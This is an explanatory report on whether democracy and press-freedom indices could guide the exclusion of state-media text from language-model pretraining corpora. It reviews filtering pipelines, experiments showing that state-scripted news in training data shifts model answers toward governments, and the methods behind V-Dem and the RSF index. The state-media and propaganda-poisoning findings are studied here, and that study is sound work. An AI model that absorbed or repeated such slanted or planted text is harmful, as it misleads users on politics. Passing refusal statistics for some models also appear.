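# Using democracy and press freedom indices to decide what AI training data to exclude

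## What it would mean to filter training data by an index

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text called its pretraining corpus. Most of this text comes from the public web, where governments own, fund or direct many of the news outlets. A developer who wants less material from those outlets could use an existing rating. Political scientists score countries for democracy, press-freedom groups score them for the conditions journalists work under, and one research centre sorts individual broadcasters and news agencies by how far a government controls them. The developer would pick a threshold or category and, before training begins, delete documents from the countries or outlets it excludes.

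Filtering by an index is appealing mostly for practical reasons. No staff could read trillions of words, and a company that drew up its own list of untrustworthy countries would have to defend every entry. The ratings are public, and their makers update them each year. But they are designed to compare governments and media systems, while a company filtering training data has to decide which documents to exclude.

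### How web pages become a corpus

A corpus usually starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The best-known public collection is Common Crawl, which Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* describes as "a scrape of as much of the internet as possible". Raw crawls are full of menus, advertisements, spam and duplicates, so corpus builders extract the readable text, filter it and remove the duplicates. FineWeb is an open corpus made this way. According to Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, its English part holds over 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from crawls between 2013 and 2025. A companion corpus covers 1,868 pairings of a language with a script, so Serbian counts once in Latin letters and once in Cyrillic.

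The filter that takes the least computing uses only a page's web address. The developer keeps a blocklist of domains and excludes every page from them, whatever its content. An index would most naturally be used for this kind of filter, once someone had turned its countries or outlets into a list of domains.

Other filters examine the text, though often not its meaning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a filtering sequence modelled on the pipeline for Dolma 3, another open corpus. Rules on document length, word length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words follow the address blocklist. A language detector then keeps only pages that it rates at least 65% likely to be English, and further quality filters remove text that does not look like natural prose. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) applied simple rules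 of this kind, dropping any document with fewer than 50 words or with digits making up more than 11% of its characters. A professionally edited state newspaper should pass all these filters easily, since its sentences are long enough and its spelling is good.

Filtering by topic or viewpoint takes more work. In one method, software groups documents that use similar words, and a person reads the typical words of each group and decides which groups to drop. In another, developers train a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document for some property such as educational value, and discard documents that score on the wrong side of a cut-off.

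### The four ratings

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that rates countries on democracy. Its main democracy indices run from 0 to 1 and rely largely on the judgments of recruited experts, typically five or more per question. The latest edition, version 16, dates from March 2026, according to V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026), and scores 179 countries for 2025.

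Freedom House, a US nonprofit, has rated political rights and civil liberties since 1973 in its report *Freedom in the World*. The unit rated is again the country or territory. According to the report, outside analysts make the assessments using news articles, local contacts and on-the-ground research. The 2026 edition, the 53rd, covers 195 countries and 13 territories (Freedom House, *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025*, 2026). Each gets a score out of 100 and a status of Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

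Reporters Without Borders (RSF) publishes the World Press Freedom Index, which ranks 180 countries and territories on a score from 0 to 100. According to The Communication Initiative, the score combines a count of abuses against journalists and outlets with specialists' answers to a questionnaire. The latest edition, the *2026 RSF Index* (2026), came out in spring and ranks Norway first and Eritrea last.

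Unlike the other indices, State Media Monitor rates individual outlets. The Media and Journalism Research Center, a think tank, runs it and classifies state and public media by who pays for them, who owns and governs them, and who decides what they publish. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* uses those three factors to define seven categories, from full state control to independent public media. The November 2026 edition covers 588 outlets and media groups in 168 jurisdictions, and State Media Monitor's *Global Study* (2026) classes 493 of them, or 83.8%, as controlled or captured by governments or interests tied to the state. The database includes a private outlet only if people linked to the state persistently control its coverage, so it leaves out most privately owned media, including newspapers that are merely partisan.

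### Propaganda, state control and public service

Propaganda and state media are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably, and a filter that treats them as the same will delete the wrong text. Propaganda is communication designed to win an audience over to its sponsor's view. The term describes a text and its purpose, whether the text comes from a government, a company or a church. State-controlled media are outlets whose editorial line a government controls, whoever owns or funds them. A public-service broadcaster such as the BBC is publicly funded or owned but makes its editorial decisions independently of the government.

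State Media Monitor uses "state-controlled" more strictly, for outlets whose funding, governance and editorial line are all controlled by the government. It calls an outlet "captured" if the government controls the editorial line and either funding or governance, but not both. Li and colleagues merge these categories into a single "controlled" group. The merged group is more useful for filtering, because the concern is who shapes the text.

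The broadcasters under the US Agency for Global Media, including Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, show that state funding, state control and propaganda are different things. The US government funds them, but until 2024 State Media Monitor counted the agency, like the BBC, as editorially independent. In 2025 it reclassified the agency as state-controlled. When Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to English FineWeb, 58.3% of the 15.7 million pages from American state media were classed as controlled. Under the previous year's labels, the figure would have been zero. Roughly nine million pages, many of them years old, changed category although their text had not changed. Reporters Without Borders laments the cuts to these broadcasters in countries where they were "some of the last reliable sources of information". The agency's new label does not settle whether a Voice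 of America report from 2016 is propaganda.

People also use the word "propaganda" to attack their opponents. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* study which found that government control of the media already affects what models answer, because it can serve as a "political cudgel" against rival media. They write instead of "state-coordinated media", meaning text that a state scripts or curates, wherever it ends up. A developer would do well to be just as careful. Someone can check and refute the claim that a government agency wrote an article, whereas calling the article propaganda starts an argument about motives in which the company would be taking a side.

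### What has to be true for the filter to work

Suppose a developer excludes news from every country below some score on an index. This rule works only if the country's score is right, the score is a good guide to each outlet, and the outlet is a good guide to each document.

V-Dem's best estimate for the United States on its Liberal Democracy index in 2025 is 0.57, with an uncertainty range of 0.51 to 0.62 that has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. A cut-off at 0.60 would exclude American news based on the best estimate, although the true value could easily be above the cut-off. A different index might lead to a different decision. Freedom House gave the United States 81 points out of 100 for the same year and kept it in the Free category.

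Even a perfect country score describes the conditions journalists work in rather than what they write. Reporters Without Borders, as quoted by DW, defines press freedom as the ability of journalists to produce news "independent of political, economic, legal, and social interference". That ability can be very low in a country where a few reporters still do honest work, and exiled Russian journalists still write in Russian. Outlets within a country also differ. Among the non-English pages from Spanish state media that Li and colleagues found, about 75% came from controlled outlets and 18% from independent ones, so a single score for Spain would misdescribe one group or the other. A filter built on State Media Monitor avoids this problem because its labels apply to outlets, but each label has to be correct for the year the article appeared.

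Judging a document by its outlet can cause errors in both directions. State news agencies also publish soccer results and weather forecasts, and Waight and colleagues used those topics as a baseline for their Chinese data because the state does not control them closely. State text also appears outside state outlets. Of the documents in a large Chinese-language corpus that shared long passages with state-coordinated news, only 12% were on a known government or news domain. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of 2,183 search results in nine languages, shows a similar pattern for Russia. Trained coders marked which results supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative, and a blocklist of sources missed most of those because mainstream sites carried such material too. The proportions may differ in a training corpus, but a blocklist would still miss such material on mainstream sites.

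These errors compound. If each of the three inferences held for 90% of documents, and their failures were independent, all three would hold for only about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The real rates are unknown and the failures are probably not independent, but the example shows why a respectable index can still make a poor filter.

### Exclusion, review and audit

How much those errors matter depends on what the developer does with the rating. The bluntest use is automatic exclusion, which removes every document past the threshold without human review. It is cheap, and the company can state the rule in a sentence. But each mistake in the rating leads directly to missing text, and some languages lose far more than others. In Li and colleagues' data, state media supply about 0.2% of English pages in the 2025 crawls but 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and controlled outlets account for more than half of the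 Uyghur share. Excluding those outlets would delete around a tenth of the Uyghur web text while barely affecting English.

A low score or a "controlled" label can instead send a document to a second check, by a classifier or by a person reading a sample. This check might remove an outlet's article about the president but keep its football results. It takes more work and only corrects the error of flagging harmless text. State-written text reposted on a site that no list includes never reaches the second check.

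In an audit, researchers use the rating as a variable to measure what a corpus contains or how a model behaves, without removing anything. Li and colleagues matched State Media Monitor's outlets to 1,183 web addresses and counted their pages in FineWeb. They found that controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the late rise occurred because independent publishers blocked crawlers while controlled outlets stayed in the data. Waight and colleagues audited models instead. Their measure of media freedom came from the World Press Freedom Index, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*.

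An audit can tolerate a fair amount of error in individual labels, as long as the errors don't all lean the same way. Li and colleagues repeated their count with the 2022 labels, from before the American broadcasters changed category, and the controlled share still rose steeply, from 33% to 82%. But if the labels had been used to exclude pages automatically, the choice between the two sets would have determined whether about nine million American pages stayed in the corpus.

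### What developers are known to do

A brief search found no developer that has disclosed a filter built on any of the four ratings, though it did not cover the large laboratories' own training-data disclosures. The known filters use other criteria. For TildeOpen, a model for European languages from the Latvian company Tilde, Bergmanis and colleagues used lists of sites sanctioned by the EU or restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and added a topic filter for Russian text.

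The volunteers who built Lapa, a Ukrainian model, filtered their pretraining data by what each text said, without considering its country or outlet. Their leader, Yuriy Paniv, describes the method in dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*. The team took propaganda claims that fact-checkers had already paired with rebuttals, used other models to generate more such pairs, and developed a classifier to score how true or false a text is. They then removed the texts it marked as propaganda. The filter covered only the roughly 35 billion tokens the team added. Lapa builds on Google's Gemma 3, and Paniv says nobody could check by hand the trillions of tokens behind that model.

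AI developers can also buy ratings of individual outlets from NewsGuard, a company that assesses the reliability of news sites. It offers its ratings of 35,000 sources for "model training" and for systems that look up documents while answering. *Detox Your AI*, the page that advertises the service, does not name a developer that has used the ratings to filter a pretraining corpus.

Commercial developers publish so little about their training data that they could be filtering it by an index without anyone outside knowing. Waight and colleagues write in Good Authority that AI companies could have spotted and excluded state-coordinated text, but outsiders cannot inspect the data to check. The researchers instead tested the finished models by giving them the first half of a distinctive phrase from Chinese state-coordinated news and checking whether they could complete it. The models sometimes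 could, so some of that text had probably got through any filters the companies used.

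## Evidence that state-controlled media changes what models say

Text from state-controlled media can affect a chatbot's answer in two ways. The model may have learned from the text during training, in which case the user cannot see its influence. Or the chatbot may find the text through a web search while answering, and then it usually links to the page. An exclusion filter on pretraining data affects only what the model learns in training. Many tests of chatbots and propaganda let the chatbot search the web, so they are weak evidence for or against such a filter.

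The fullest evidence on training comes from a May 2026 *Nature* paper by Waight and colleagues, which contains six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. The researchers say that no single study is decisive and that each has other possible explanations, but they argue that state influence on the training data best explains all six results together.

### State text in the training data

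The researchers searched for state-coordinated text in the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared these documents with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to central government scripts, and with nearly 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. A document counted as a match if its overlap in five-word sequences with one of these articles scored at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (identical sequences). Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs for signs of copying. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

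About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the corpus. The rate was much higher among documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from about 3% to 24%, according to the project's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*. It was highest for documents mentioning the Communist Party's Central Committee plenums. A model trained on this corpus would therefore learn a good deal of what it knows about Chinese politics, in Chinese, from state-approved wording.

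The paper reports that the 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio overstates the gap, because it compares copied passages found anywhere on the web with pages hosted on one site. When the researchers searched for both kinds of text in the same way, they found 12 times as many matches for the state's text as for Wikipedia's. However, the two collections of state text cover only some of the ways the Chinese government directs the news. Matching against the state news agency Xinhua and the main television bulletin gave higher rates, though that material is less tightly scripted.

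In the phrase-completion test described earlier, Waight and colleagues used the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, and counted near-copies as completions. Five commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web text. These percentages don't measure how much state text the companies used, because models memorise only a small part of their training data, mainly wording that recurs often, and the researchers chose the phrases most likely to have been memorised.

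### Training a model on more of it

The third study is the only one that changes a model's training. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, a fairly small model from Meta with freely downloadable weights, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained government-scripted news, the second contained other news from state-controlled papers on similar topics and from the same years, and the third contained general Chinese web text with the state-coordinated documents removed. They then gave each version the same English-language training in answering questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the base model, which was Llama 2 with the question-answering training but no extra documents.

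After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This figure measures how often the answers shifted, not how far, but some shifts were large. When asked "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese, the base model answered that it was. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country, while the version trained on general web text still called it autocratic.

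All three sets made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. The comparison with unscripted news on the same subjects is the most informative, because it suggests that the government's wording has an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. General web text with no detectable state scripting also moved the model in the government's favour, so a filter that removes the state's articles might leave some of the slant in place.

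The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It also appeared in languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese, and to a smaller degree in English.

One of the referees for *Nature* objected that the experiment did not resemble commercial training. The referee wrote that a company mixes state news with neutral and even hostile text in a vast corpus, whereas this was a small model fed almost nothing but propaganda. The researchers replied that state text makes up a large share of CulturaX on sensitive subjects, and that two of their three training sets were not scripted propaganda. But they conceded the main point, and they describe the study as showing a plausible mechanism. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese before, so a few thousand articles made up an unusually large part of what it learned in that language. The articles also came at the end of its pretraining,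 and the researchers themselves caution in Good Authority that recently added documents influence a model more. A repeat with the newer Llama 3.1 addresses the concern that the result was peculiar to one model, but not the concerns about how little Chinese the model had seen or when the articles were added.

The experiment tested the effect of adding state text, so it doesn't directly show what would happen if a developer filtered it out. The direct test would be to train two large models from scratch, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without state media, and compare their answers. Waight and colleagues considered training many models on different mixes of data but judged it prohibitively expensive. Removing state media could easily have a smaller effect than adding it, since much of the same wording would remain on other sites and the model would still go through a company's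 later training, which may shift its answers in another direction. Some filtering already takes place. A Meta spokesperson told NPR in 2026 that the company's protections include "filtering the data the model learns from", but did not describe the filter.

### The same question in two languages

If state text in Chinese has shaped commercial models, their answers about the Chinese government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language so that raters could compare a pair without knowing which answer came from which prompt. Nine research assistants rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

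The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more systems. The gap was wider in the larger model of each pair they tested: 88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Several models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favorable in Chinese than in English. The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found a gap in the same direction. It used only questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

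Another possible explanation for the language gap is that people may write more warmly about their own country in their own language, whether or not a government tells them to, and a model trained on their writing would pick that up. The training experiment suggests this is not the full explanation, because scripted news had more effect than other Chinese text. But that experiment used a different model, and nobody outside the companies can separate the two influences in GPT or Claude. The referee who had objected to the training experiment also found the language gap unsurprising, since models reflect their data. The researchers answered that it was not a foregone conclusion, because the gap persisted even though models share much of their internal machinery across languages and companies train them afterwards towards values that probably do not favour authoritarian governments.

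A smaller study in the paper's supplement shows that the same mechanism applies to information other than propaganda. The researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccines. The models most often gave the American schedule. When a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models were more likely to give the official national answer the more exclusive the language was to that country. Here the state's influence on the training data helps users, and a filter that excluded all government text would remove that benefit.

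### Thirty-seven countries and one index

The sixth study is the most relevant to using indices, because it relates the behaviour of models to the World Press Freedom Index. Waight and colleagues wanted countries whose media dominate the text in a language. They started from 160 languages that a standard detection program can identify in Common Crawl, and kept countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official national language. They dropped languages that GPT-4o handled badly, which they tested by translating English questions into each language and back and measuring how much the meaning changed.

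That left 37 countries, from Sweden and Estonia to Vietnam and Turkmenistan. The index placed six of them in its worst category, "very serious", four in "difficult", sixteen in "problematic", five in "satisfactory" and six in "good". Russian, Arabic, Spanish and French are absent, so the study provides no direct evidence about some of the languages in which a developer would be most likely to consider a filter.

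Each country's score was the average of its 2022 and 2023 values, because the models were trained on data up to 2023 and Reporters Without Borders changed its method in 2022. For each country, the researchers asked four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, about 134 questions on the country, its institutions and its leaders, in both English and the national language. A judge model then decided which of the two answers to each question reflected more positively on the country, comparing them once with both in English and once with both in the national language. GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models and Claude Opus judged the Anthropic ones. The results were much the same when GPT-4o judged all four.

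The less free a country's press, the more the national-language answers favoured the country compared with the English answers. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the national-language answers were slightly harsher. The researchers connect the harsher answers with earlier findings that competition between news outlets can increase demand for negative news.

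Several checks support the pattern. It mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead of the country whose language they were using, so the models' answers were not simply more positive in some languages. Answers in the languages of less free countries did lean somewhat towards China, however. Using Spanish instead of English as the point of comparison made little difference. Using Chinese also made little difference, except for Claude Sonnet.

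The evidence is weaker for questions about leaders, where the differences between free and unfree countries were much smaller, especially for the Claude models. The researchers suspect that Claude avoids judging individual politicians. The choice of leaders may also have reduced the differences. GPT-4o drew up the list, and for most countries it included two opposition figures and two from the government. Praise for an opposition leader may reflect well on a country without being praise for its government. More generally, asking which answer is more favorable to a country only approximately tests whether the answer is pro-government.

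### Other measures of media freedom

A referee from comparative politics suggested trying V-Dem's variables as well, since governments differ in their ability to control what appears online. Waight and colleagues added five:

| V-Dem variable | What it rates |
|---|---|
| Content regulation | How much political content the law lets the state remove from the internet |
| Censorship in practice | How often the government blocks or filters political information online |
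| Censorship capacity | Whether the government has the technical means to block sites |
| Freedom of expression | How far the government respects press freedom and political, academic and cultural expression |
| Indoctrination coherence | How far the media can deliver a single political doctrine |

Four of the other measures gave much the same results as the World Press Freedom Index. Censorship capacity did less well because a country such as Haiti has little technical means of blocking websites but does not have an especially free press. The agreement among the four makes it unlikely that the main finding results only from how Reporters Without Borders combines its abuse counts and questionnaires.

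### Why the correlation does not validate a filter

The study tested whether a country's average press freedom correlates with the average slant of answers in its language. That does not validate the index as a filter for training data, because filtering requires knowing which outlets, and ultimately which documents, produce the slant.

Suppose a country has ten news sites. The government controls two of them, which publish most of the pages and are free to read, while the other eight are small and independent. The country would probably score badly on press freedom, and a model trained on its web would probably lean towards the government, which would fit the trend that Waight and colleagues found. But a rule that excluded news based on the country's score would wrongly remove the eight independent sites, whose text is the most likely to correct the slant.

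Missing text could produce the same correlation. Governments that script the news usually censor it too, and the researchers treat censorship as half of the mechanism because it removes criticism before crawlers can collect it. If a model describes a government favourably because critics could not publish, deleting state media will not restore their criticism. Press freedom also tends to correlate with other factors, such as national wealth and the amount of text available in a language, which may affect the answers independently. These problems do not weaken the finding that media control and model behaviour are related, but they mean that the study supports using the index to decide which languages to audit more closely, and gives much less support to using it to decide what to delete.

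### Newer models

The paper's main experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of its authors, has since led a rerun on models current in May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Across 38 countries, presumably the original 37 plus China, he reports a very strong correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) between press freedom and how much more favourable the national-language answers were. The pattern had therefore persisted through two years of improvements in capability and safety training.

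The new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones. According to the project's *Cross-National Audit*, a panel of six models now judges most of the systems, and the researchers leave out questions that a model refused to answer. In the original study, refusals went to the judge like any other answer. This change matters for some systems. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6% of the questions in the cross-country study, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. Messing also found that newer models complete far more of the distinctive Chinese state phrases, but part of that rise may come from changes in the test, since *Memorization Evidence* describes different instructions and a longer permitted answer for the new models.

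DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that a small gap between languages can hide state influence. In *Model Audit*, the judges preferred its Chinese answers about China only 59% of the time, which looks almost balanced, because its English answers were already strongly favourable to the Chinese government. A developer could also close the gap by having the model translate every question into English internally, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove a symptom without removing the influence itself. To know whether an exclusion filter had worked, a company would have to examine the answers themselves as well as the difference between them.

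### What chatbots find when they search the web

The evidence on live search is more mixed. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) examined who owns news sites in 77 countries and which sources seven AI systems cite, using State Media Monitor's labels to identify state-controlled outlets. It measured the ratio of an outlet's share of a country's AI citations to its share of the country's news traffic, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. In data from mostly English questions, covering 26 countries with state-controlled outlets, the typical ratio for those outlets ranged from 0.50 for Microsoft's Copilot to 0.99 for Grok. The systems showed no sign of citing state-controlled outlets more than their audience would predict, and Copilot may have cited them less.

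A second dataset contained questions from real users, about 40% of them in languages other than English. When people asked in their country's national language and the system cited that country's outlets, state-controlled media received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. This gap arose mainly because the systems cited commercial outlets at only 0.61 times their share of traffic, while they cited state outlets at 1.01 times theirs. Paywalls and blocks on AI crawlers may be part of the reason commercial outlets were cited so little, as they are for the changing mix of news in training corpora.

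This result rests on 2,961 citations in 16 countries. When Carragher gave each country equal weight and compared citations of state media with its traffic, only ten countries had usable data, and the estimate was so imprecise that it was compatible with either heavy over-citation or heavy under-citation. Language clearly mattered for Russia and China. Russian questions produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as English ones did, and Mandarin questions produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. Carragher recommends treating the findings on AI as hypotheses for longer studies to test. The findings resemble the pattern in Waight's work, but they concern which pages a search returns, and a developer could remove all of those outlets from the training corpus without changing the citations.

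Chatbots can also cite an outlet without presenting its claims as true. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that NPR, the American broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard in July. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies since December 2025, and the researchers wrote two English questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six popular chatbots, all with web access, rejected the false claims about three quarters of the time. An answer that repeated the claim and added a warning further down did not count as a rejection.

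The chatbots challenged false claims more often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that some search engines show above their results did worse than the ordinary results, and Bing's failed to debunk the claim in most cases. Google objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use, which is a fair point about how often people encounter these errors but less so about what happens when they do.

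NPR found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines did. But Claude's answers that failed to debunk a claim cited these sites more often than its answers that succeeded. The sites may have caused these failures, or the hardest questions may have been those with few good sources.

Earlier audits found worse results. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* covered a 2024 NewsGuard test in which ten chatbots repeated Russian false claims in about a third of answers. The two tests used different claims and scoring, so comparing their results does not measure progress precisely. Neither test provides much evidence about the slant that Waight and colleagues measured, because a chatbot can correctly say that Russia shelled the monastery and still describe a government more favorably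 in one language than in another. A search can settle who shelled the monastery, but slant is largely a matter of tone and emphasis.

Some researchers doubt that governments trying to influence AI are causing the errors in live search. In a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and Makhortykh (2025) found little evidence that Russia had succeeded in "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with disinformation. Only 5% of the answers repeated a false claim, and 8% referred to a Kremlin-linked disinformation site, usually with a warning. They attribute these cases mainly to data voids, subjects on which there is so little reliable information that poor sources dominate the search results. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has similarly found that AI tools make more mistakes where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack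 and others have also found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers on such questions.

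## How experts' answers become a country score, and how far the experts agree

A filter that excludes text by country score depends on the judgment of very few people. V-Dem, for example, aims to have five experts answer each question about a country. The three country indices differ most in how they handle disagreement among experts. V-Dem measures and publishes it, while Freedom House and Reporters Without Borders publish scores without a margin of error.

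### V-Dem's experts and their questions

V-Dem recruits experts separately for each of its surveys, which cover subjects such as elections, the courts and the media. It usually signs up seven or more people per survey and country, because some never finish (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*). The latest edition averaged 5.1 experts. About three quarters of the experts hold a PhD, and roughly 70% work at a university. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials.

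At least three of the five experts should be nationals or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem makes exceptions where it can't find qualified people who are independent of the regime, or where taking part could put them in danger. The scores for these countries may therefore depend more on experts living abroad, and they are often the countries that a filter against state media would target. V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret, partly for their safety and partly because governments have an incentive to influence the ratings.

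Six of the media questions feed V-Dem's freedom of expression index, according to CNTI, a research centre on news and technology. They cover:

- government censorship of the press and broadcasters
- harassment of journalists
- self-censorship
- media bias
- how far print and broadcast outlets criticise the government
- how wide a range of political perspectives they carry

The same index also includes questions on private discussion and on academic and cultural expression, which have little to do with news.

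For each question, the expert picks one of several ordered answers, usually numbered 0 to 4. On censorship, 0 means the government's attempts to censor are direct and routine, and 4 means it rarely attempts to censor major media. Some questions include a real country as a reference point. On freedom of movement, V-Dem's codebook gives North Korea as an example of the lowest answer. The experts work alone, can rate each year separately, and state how confident they are in each answer.

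The political scientist Seraphine Maerz points out that V-Dem's experts assign scores without recording the factual basis for them. She proposes using language models to compile background information, with references, that the experts could check. Currently, a developer challenged over excluding a country could show that an expert gave it a 1 for censorship, but not which acts of censorship the expert had in mind.

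### Why two experts give different answers

Two experts can know the same facts about a country and still disagree over whether its government "mostly" or only "somewhat" respects a freedom, because they use the answer scale differently. Researchers call this differential item functioning. Experts also make mistakes, such as missing an arrest or trusting a bad report. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how V-Dem tries to separate these mistakes from differences in how experts use the scale.

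The model assumes that each country has a true level of, say, freedom from censorship in a given year. Nobody can observe this level directly. Each expert perceives it with some error, compares the perception with a personal set of cut-off points, and reports the answer whose range it falls in. The chance that expert r gives answer k is:

**Φ(γ_rk − β_r z) − Φ(γ_r,k−1 − β_r z)**

- **z** is the country's true level that year. Across all countries and years, z averages about 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1.
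- **γ_rk** is the point at which expert r moves from answer k to the next answer up, and **γ_r,k−1** is the point at which the same expert moves from the answer below up to k. Both are in units of the expert's own typical error. The lowest answer has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit.
- **β_r** is the expert's reliability, which equals 1 divided by the typical size of the expert's errors. An expert with a β near zero is practically guessing.
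- **Φ** is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The first term is the chance that the expert's perception falls below the top of the range for answer k. Subtracting the chance that it falls below the bottom gives the chance that it falls within the range.

Suppose z is 0.5 and two experts both have a reliability of 1.2, so β_r z is 0.6. The lenient expert's cut-off points are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The strict expert wants to see more freedom before giving a higher answer, so each of their cut-off points is 0.6 higher. The lenient expert's chance of answering 3 is Φ(1.5 − 0.6) − Φ(0.5 − 0.6), or about 36%. The strict expert's chance is Φ(2.1 − 0.6) − Φ(1.1 − 0.6), or about 24%.

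| Answer | Lenient expert | Strict expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least free) | 2% | 7% |
| 1 | 12% | 24% |
| 2 | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 36% | 24% |
| 4 (most free) | 18% | 7% |

The lenient expert will most likely answer 3 and the strict one 2, although both are judging the same country and are equally good at it. Many expert surveys average the answers, so the score depends on whether the project happened to recruit strict experts. V-Dem's model estimates each expert's cut-off points from the pattern of their answers and adjusts for them. It does not rate an expert as less reliable for always scoring a step above the others, as long as that expert's scores move up and down with theirs.

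### Putting experts on different countries on one scale

This adjustment works well within a country, because its experts have usually rated many of the same years. It is much harder across countries, because most experts rate only one country. If everyone rating one country were strict and everyone rating another were lenient, no one could tell from their answers alone.

V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period. About 12% have done so, and they cover 2.5 countries each on average. Another 350 or so rated several countries for a single year, and those ratings are now used only to calibrate the experts' cut-off points. V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries with no names or dates. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same information, so differences in their ratings mostly reflect different standards. Rating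 the vignettes is optional, but often nearly 80% of returning experts have done it. When experts can't agree even on which vignette describes the freer country, V-Dem considers the vignette poor and writes a new one. In 2018 it replaced about 20% of the worst-performing vignettes.

Even so, the links between countries are sparse. The model compensates by assuming that experts on the same country have similar cut-off points and that countries don't differ too much from the world average. It also starts each country's score from the average of its experts' raw answers, weighted by their confidence. Without that starting point, the model pulled some northern European countries towards the middle of the scale even though their experts had given them perfect marks. But a country with few links to others stays close to its raw average, and if its experts are unusually strict, there is little data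 to correct for it.

Pemstein and colleagues accept that they can't rule out problems in comparing countries. A historian who follows one country over time can tolerate this, because the scores from a panel that is always strict will still show when censorship got worse. But a filter with one cut-off for the whole world depends on comparisons between countries, which are the hardest comparisons to make with the model.

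### From several questions to one index

V-Dem combines the answers to related questions into an index using factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates what the answers have in common. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for each question, so the index reflects the uncertainty about individual questions.

A developer could use one of V-Dem's better-known democracy indices instead of the media questions. The Electoral Democracy Index has five components: free expression, clean elections, freedom of association, voting rights and whether voters choose their officials. The score is the midpoint between a weighted average of the five and their product. For example, a country might score 1.0 for voting rights and elected officials, 0.9 for clean elections, 0.8 for association and only 0.5 for free expression. The weighted average is 0.80 and the product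 is 0.36, so the country's index score is 0.58.

If two of the numbers are swapped, so that the country has a fairly free press and dubious elections, the index is still 0.58, because the formula gives the two components equal weight. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy index adds further components unrelated to the news, such as the rule of law and checks on the executive. For filtering news, the separate media questions would be a much better basis than either index.

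### Reporters Without Borders

The World Press Freedom Index, which deals more directly with journalism, uses a questionnaire answered by specialists, including journalists, researchers and human rights defenders. Since 2022 Reporters Without Borders has used their answers and its count of abuses to score each country from 0 to 100 on five components: political context, legal framework, economic context, sociocultural context and safety. The country's overall score is the simple average of the five.

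| Score | Band |
|---|---|
| 85 to 100 | Good |
| 70 to 85 | Satisfactory |
| 55 to 70 | Problematic |
| 40 to 55 | Difficult |
| 0 to 40 | Very serious |

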